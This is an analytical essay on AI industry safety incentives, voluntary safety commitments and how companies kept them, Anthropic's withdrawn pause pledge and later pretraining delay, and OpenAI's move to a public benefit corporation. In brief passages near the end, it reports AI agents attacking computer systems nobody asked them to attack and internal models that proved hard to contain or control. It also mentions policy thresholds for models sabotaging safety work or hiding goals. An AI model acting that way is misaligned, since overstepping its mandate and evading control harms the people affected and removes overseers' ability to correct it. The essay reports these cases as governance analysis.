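Most AI reaches customers through other businesses, and competition among those businesses can encourage safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Safety training reduces such accidents and therefore the cost of serving each customer, which lets the agency take business from its rivals.

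Each agency wants that advantage, so together they generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. Competition raises safety spending here because the agency that makes a mistake also bears the consequences.

The supplier has weaker incentives. It trains the underlying model before bargaining with each agency over the fee, so it receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Suppose extra training would cost the supplier $10 million and save its customers $15 million. If the supplier could recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it would lose $2.5 million on the training. Frontier developers are in the same position whenever they sell a model to other businesses.

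Tsoy covers everyday errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results don't contradict the race models. A company could reasonably spend heavily to stop its chatbot from embarrassing a bank while spending too little to prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone.

Competition can make companies release products too late as well as too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. Releasing early can win a larger share of the market, but it also shows the rival whether the technology is safe. When tests predict safety poorly and both products use similar technology, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. A rush to release becomes more likely as the advantage of being first grows and as the two technologies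 become more alike, while better tests can make it more or less likely. Choi and colleagues see both an advantage to being first and similar technology in AI, because early users supply data that improve a product and most systems build on a few underlying models.

### What liability or customer demand would change

In the two-company example, suppose liability made the winner pay an extra 100 if it caused a disaster. Both companies would then cut their speed spending from 40% to 25%, and the risk would fall from 20% to 12.5%. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize would have the same effect by reducing the gain from coming first. Tan recommends combining liability with prize-sharing.

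Too much liability can keep useful products off the market. Choi and colleagues find that a company without rivals weighs the risk correctly when the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it captures. If customers enjoy three quarters of the benefit from a new model, making the developer pay for all the harm would be too much. When the company has a rival, even perfectly set liability may not be enough, because the company still gains from getting ahead.

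The harder problem is collecting damages after a catastrophe, when neither the company nor a court may be left. Tan argues that liability could still deter such disasters, because the same failures could cause smaller accidents, and a company can't be sure beforehand which will happen. That works only if developers expect courts to hold them responsible for the smaller accidents. A legal minimum safety standard applies before any accident happens. Tsoy finds that such standards raise safety spending whether they apply to the company that supplies a model or to the firms that use it, although very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

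Customer demand would help most where buyers can see that a product is safer and benefit from that themselves, as a bank does when a model leaks fewer records. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for a supplier that is less likely to cause a catastrophe, because the supplier's rivals could still cause one. A very large buyer, such as a national government, could reduce this problem by demanding the same precautions from every developer that wants its business.

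## The 2023 White House commitments and how companies kept them

A government can also ask every developer to take the same precautions. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models, guard them against theft and tell the public about the models' limits. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments were voluntary, and a company that broke them faced no penalty.

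### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies would:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it;
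4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-made audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
7. research the risks AI poses to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments were loosely worded. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4. A company that stayed slightly behind the leader could release successive models without having to produce a safety report. For the companies that signed in September, a new model only had to be more powerful than their own previous best to be covered. Companies would "work toward" sharing information and "commit generally" to protecting children and privacy. They would mark AI-made images only in products introduced after they had developed a marking system. The text set no deadline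 for developing that system or for producing the safety reports. Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments involved outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Some vagueness in the commitments was reasonable in 2023, because nobody had settled on a good way to test for dangerous abilities. The White House also presented the commitments as a first step, to remain in effect until regulations covered the same issues.

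### How researchers scored 16 companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes/no tests, each drawn from a passage of the original text. Applying the tests to 16 companies took 480 decisions. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. Random scoring would produce agreement about half the time, so the commitments left even careful readers a lot of room to disagree. The whole team discussed the cases on which the two researchers differed.

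Anthropic's score for protecting model weights, for example, was based on three tests. Its answers to two of them came from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which describes the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable.

| Test | What Anthropic had published | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls specific to model weights | It was introducing controls to protect weights, some of which require two people to act together | 1 |
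| A programme to detect threats from insiders | The RSP indicates that one exists | 1 |
| Access to weights only for staff who need it | The RSP discusses access controls but doesn't say that they restrict access to weights | 0 |

Two points out of three is 67%, which OpenAI and Microsoft also scored. A company's overall score is the share of all 30 tests it passes, so public reporting, with seven tests, counts more than twice as much as protecting weights.

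OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last at 13.3%. The average was 53%, but it varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Number of tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
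| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 17% average and the count of 11 companies scoring zero both include a zero for Palantir, a software company that doesn't develop frontier models. The detailed tables instead give Palantir all three points by default, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies on zero.

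Other scoring choices also affect the results. Half the companies made no audio or image models and automatically got full marks for labelling them. Four of the 13 points scored by Cohere, a Canadian developer of text models, come from this rule. The score for rewarding outsiders, by contrast, is probably too low. Under the White House text, companies could either set up a new reward scheme or add AI to an existing one, but Wang and colleagues made each option a separate test. A company that did exactly what it promised could score 50%. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one, so half kept this promise.

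The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership earned points for sharing information, even though the forum announced its information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, after the study's cut-off. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works. But at most two of the 30 points are in question, so they can't explain the gap of 33 percentage points.

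### When a company says nothing

A company that had acted on a commitment could still score zero in this study if the researchers found no adequate public evidence of it. Salesforce had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because it didn't say whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Google got no point for securing the weights of its Gemini models, because it had published no specifics. Google has strong commercial reasons to stop a rival from copying Gemini, so it would be very surprising if it took no precautions. The score for protecting weights probably understates what companies do more than any other score.

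Wang and colleagues accept that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and that describing security in detail can help thieves. They still think it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises in public, partly to earn public trust, and outsiders cannot check a promise that leaves no evidence. At least one company had also disclosed each of the three weight protections, so some openness was evidently possible. They recommend that future commitments include a public report, perhaps after six months, in which each company says what it did and which of those steps it would not have taken without the commitments.

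This is a good argument for requiring disclosure, but the 53% still doesn't measure what companies did. The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers took companies at their word. Anthropic got its point for an insider-threat programme because a document indicated that one existed, and no outsider tested whether it worked. The study also can't show how much the companies would have done without the White House commitments.

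### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the eight White House commitments in shorter form and adds an easier one to check, that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would state how much risk was intolerable, how it would stay below that level, and what it would do if it couldn't. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

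About a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

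The number was still 12 in December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared what the frameworks contained. Nine defined capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Several companies had therefore met the deadline with a document that left out part of what they had promised to include. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the watchdog group also found that AI companies had fallen short of their safety promises, but it credited many of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons.

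In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected, because industries with decades of accidents behind them set a hard standard. Even so, a company could score much higher, 54%, by copying the best practice found in any rival's framework. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a release. Outsiders often can't tell from such wording whether a company has kept to its framework.

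### Models released before their safety reports

Both sets of commitments call for public reports on new models. In 2025 three well-known developers released models without one.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and had already tested the model's safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied.

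OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get a separate report.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in late August. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. xAI also finished its safety framework in August, three months after a deadline it had set for itself.

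OpenAI's explanation is consistent with the wording of its promises, because the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1. Google's explanation is weaker, because neither text exempts experimental releases and anyone could use the model. But neither text sets a deadline for publishing a report, so even Google's delay isn't a clear breach. A deadline tied to the release would have settled whether it was. It would also have made the reports more useful, since customers and governments most need to know about a model's dangers before people start using it.

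### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Researchers collected public documents, test results and companies' answers to a survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The grades for the three leaders, Meta and xAI were:

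| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Sharing information | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

"Existential safety" refers to plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity. No company did well on this, not even those that share the most information.

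The grades depend more on the judges than the White House scores do, because each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It is also an advocate that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and some of its experts are prominent critics of the AI race. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. The ranking is still similar to the White House study's, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three places in both. The institute's survey can also draw out facts that companies hadn't published. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered it for the first time for the December 2025 edition.

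Some of the findings do not depend on grades. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published safety framework well over a year after the Seoul deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. The Seoul text let companies change their approach as long as they publicly explained why, so a company could retreat from even its most demanding promise without necessarily breaking it.

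### Why companies kept some promises and not others

In the White House study, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published tests for severe dangers, such as help with making weapons. The same commitment called for both in similarly clear terms, and the public can see either one. But describing a model's capabilities helps to sell it, while publishing its dangers may put customers off. Strict scoring also explains part of the gap, since IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published safety tests that left out the most severe dangers.

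Precise wording did less than one might expect to make companies keep their promises. Twelve companies passed the test for "advancing AI safety research", one of the vaguest promises, because many kinds of research or software tool counted. Only half the companies kept the far more specific promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws. A vague promise is easy to keep, or at least to claim to have kept. Precise wording mainly helps outsiders notice when a company has broken its promise.

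Public scrutiny probably encouraged companies to keep their Seoul commitments, since anyone could see who had published a framework by the deadline. Writing one is also cheap for a company that spends billions on computing. Five of the six signatories that had published nothing by March 2025 were based outside the United States, and they may have felt less pressure from American journalists and lawmakers.

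Pausing development is the hardest promise on the list to keep, especially for a company that expects its rivals to continue. The four leading companies that weakened their pause pledges had all met the easier Seoul commitment, which was to publish a safety framework. California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to promise less.

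## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic's pledge was the best known of the weakened pause pledges and one of the first. The company made it in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and withdrew it in February 2026 without having had to pause. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, although the pledge was no longer in force.

### The 2023 pledge

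The policy was a set of if-then rules. It listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards Anthropic would need by the time a model reached each one. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and required stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

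Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Anthropic's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. To avoid crossing a dangerous capability threshold without noticing, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. It wanted the tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of that threshold.

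The pledge had some effect. In its post on version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the need to meet ASL-3 pushed it to develop better filters for questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It activated these filters in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. So a pledge to pause can improve safety even if nobody ever pauses, as long as the company's own staff believe it.

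### Changes before 2026

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the maximum gap between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had just finished a round of tests three days late, and said the old schedule had favoured frequent tests over good ones. The new version also replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. Another change let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

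In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It could now build ASL-3 models without first defining what would trigger ASL-4. Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later.

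Anthropic said it made the May change because few employees could steal a model and the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its filters. That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard a week before it had to meet it, which gives outsiders reason to wonder how binding the standard is.

### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

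| If a model can... | Anthropic alone will... | Every developer should show that... |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | Even well-resourced teams can't reliably get around the filters or steal the model |
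| Sabotage safety work from inside an AI company | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | The model won't carry out such sabotage |
| Double the pace of AI progress | Research stronger security, log all critical development work and test models for hidden goals | Neither state-backed attackers, nor the company's own chief executive, nor the model itself is likely to cause a catastrophe |

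For the first and third rows, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard as well as its own. It offers no such assurance for the last row, where the danger is greatest, so its commitments there fall furthest short of what it thinks necessary. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without giving a reason.

To make up for the lost pledge, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets non-binding goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one success. The company had aimed to build an internal system that was at least as good at breaking its own weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to find flaws,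 and it met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are the more important addition. They must cover every public model and any internal model that adds significant danger, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. If a report's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already creating the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too.

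Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if it covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and omits so much that readers can't judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Roughly once a year, a separate outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

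In the appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safety is at least as good. If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to match it but doesn't promise to delay.

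The remaining situation is one in which one close competitor is careless. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. The company no longer promises to pause in that situation.

### Later versions, and a threshold crossed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified that "doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic remains free to pause |
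| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for it |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Latest version listed by Anthropic (2026) |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists changes to the period each report covers and to the redaction rules. The most useful change it lists is the April one on outside reviews, because it gives a body with no financial stake in the company some control over who checks the company's work.

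In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the research threshold. METR had seen far more evidence than the public could. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

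Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this statement on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, since it did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold.

Under version 2.2, a model at roughly this threshold would have needed security strong enough to stop hackers working for a government. Without it, Anthropic would have had to pause or use its escape clause. Version 3 made that level of security a recommendation to the industry, so Anthropic could reach the threshold without a commitment to pause if its security fell short.

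### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, so one company's restraint may not reduce it. If a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also fall behind and lose its ability to study the most advanced models and influence how others build them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

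In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley illustrated the reasoning with numbers. He supposed that the outcome would be good 80% of the time if Anthropic built the most powerful AI, but only 60% of the time if a rival did. If Anthropic and one rival are equally likely to build it first, the risk of a bad outcome is 30%. If Anthropic drops out, the risk rises to 40%.

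The conclusion depends on the rival behaving the same way whether or not Anthropic competes. If the rival felt less rushed and took enough care to cut its own risk below 30%, Anthropic's withdrawal would make everyone safer. Race models differ on how likely that is, especially with more than two companies. In Dearnaley's example, stopping is also permanent. A company that pauses for two months to secure its model and then resumes loses some of its lead but keeps its laboratory and influence.

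Anthropic also gives other reasons, including that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time a trial ended, a more powerful model was available. The federal government had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some safeguards may be impossible for any single company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND describes the highest of its security levels for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

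The old pledge may also have encouraged self-deception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund explain that a company facing a very costly safeguard or a pause has a reason not to admit that its model has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do this, but that it was becoming hard to be sure and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one.

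### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Kaplan denied that the rewrite was a U-turn, and every version of the policy had allowed for changes. But employees had described the pledge as much firmer than that. When a critic complained that the first RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Semafor reported that in February 2026 a board member defended the new policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

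Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks version 3.0 is better, conceded to critics that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement. Thomas said that staff could follow early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 from January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it. People who during that year took jobs at Anthropic, or argued that governments could rely on such pledges, had a fair claim to know about that discussion.

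The old escape clause weakens the charge only slightly. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without adequate protection. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic would then have added only a little to a danger its rival had created. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold without adequate protection, unless it has a clear lead.

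Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, says they always renege on costly safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". Anthropic withdrew its pledge shortly before that point. It says it met ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and no model had yet reached the higher thresholds. But it withdrew the pledge because it expected that it could not afford to meet their requirements alone, which supports Yudkowsky's wider point that companies keep such promises only while they are cheap.

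Some of the harshest critics think Anthropic was right to drop the pledge. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said the company should never have published it, but should answer for breaking it. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more favourable as they studied the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open withdrawal to a promise the company would get out of later.

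They still see a real downside to losing the pledge. A pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Anthropic would attract far less attention by describing the danger as unacceptable in a Risk Report and then defending the model's release. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

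Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have made firmer promises that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models. Neither would have put it far behind its rivals, so the argument about competitors doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make these promises.

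### OpenAI's clause, and the effect on rivals

OpenAI had adopted its own competitor clause ten months earlier, in the April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework*. That clause is stricter than either of Anthropic's later versions.

| Policy | When the company may proceed with weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Very few situations would qualify |
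| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whenever it lacks a clear lead and at least one serious rival can't show that its models are safe | Keep its own minimum protections and explain the decision in a Risk Report |

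OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after a rival has acted, and must remain more protective than that rival. Anthropic's 2026 policy sets neither condition. But OpenAI judges for itself whether its conditions are met, while Anthropic needs its board and the Trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

If two companies both have clauses like these, which let them lower their safeguards when a rival does, a single careless release could lead both to lower theirs. OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the rival limits the damage, but only if OpenAI can find out what protections the rival has.

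Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like Risk Reports in return. Eleven companies had followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, so its example matters. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their pause pledges by July 2026. OpenAI's clause came before Anthropic's rewrite, so the rewrite can't have caused it, though OpenAI may have learned from the clause Anthropic adopted in 2024. The companies more likely faced the same pressure, and each retreat probably made the next one easier to defend.

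### November 2026

In a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

Dario Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay gave two reasons for his change of mind about the speed of AI progress. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but said limits on the pace of progress would need coordination between companies and governments.

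On 18 November a group of prominent critics issued a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February withdrawal as evidence. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, as did people who want AI to develop faster. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

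Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The July statement is firmer evidence of how widespread employees' worries are, because it has a count of supporters, but it asked only for the means to slow down, not a halt.

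Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks. Anthropic had decided that it needed better security for the model's weights and better alignment than it then had, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the other steps:

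- Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, including several of its most senior leaders in building new capabilities.
- For 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making AI more capable.

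Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model's estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so it can develop better methods on existing models and use them when training begins.

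The 14-day wait may matter more if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent, and both assume that the wait applies throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

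Others thought the steps were trivial or feared a trick. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared them to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would use the time for later training stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a deception. Moving senior staff just for show would be disruptive, but outsiders can't rule out a deception without a training schedule to compare the delay with.

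Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's share price is a poor measure of what the delay will cost, but it gives no sign that shareholders would react badly to a short delay.

### What the delay means for the February argument

Anthropic waited because it had decided that its safeguards weren't good enough for its next model. The 2023 pledge would have required much the same. No rival had promised to wait, and the competitor clauses probably didn't require Anthropic to, because Amodei doesn't describe the company as having a clear lead. The delay undercuts any broad claim that a company in a race can't stop unless its rivals do. It also shows that Anthropic was still willing to hold back after withdrawing the pledge.

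The narrower argument holds, because a six-week delay with research continuing doesn't test what would happen if Anthropic stopped for a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build it first. If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic lost little of its lead in dangerous capabilities through the delay, but for the same reason society gained almost no extra time. The main benefit would be a better-protected model, if the security work succeeds.

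Amodei also wants Congress to set rules for the whole industry, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors. This proposal fits the February reasoning and partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that a company so worried about acting alone should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the proposed 60-day minimum.

Waiting will be harder for Anthropic in January if the security work is late and a rival has just released a stronger model. The 2023 pledge would have required the company to keep waiting. Amodei has now said that it will, but the current policy allows the company to change its mind. In April, Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

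## OpenAI's change from nonprofit control to a public benefit corporation

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge because nobody outside the company could enforce it. OpenAI's founders had tried to prevent such reversals by putting a nonprofit in charge. Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board, which had no duty to make money for investors, controlled the whole enterprise. OpenAI then converted its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), in which investors own ordinary shares and the nonprofit keeps special powers over safety.

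### The nonprofit and the profit caps

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Donations couldn't pay for the computers it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board ran the subsidiary and could cancel a product even if investors lost money. OpenAI also promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. To avoid a race, OpenAI's charter said that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

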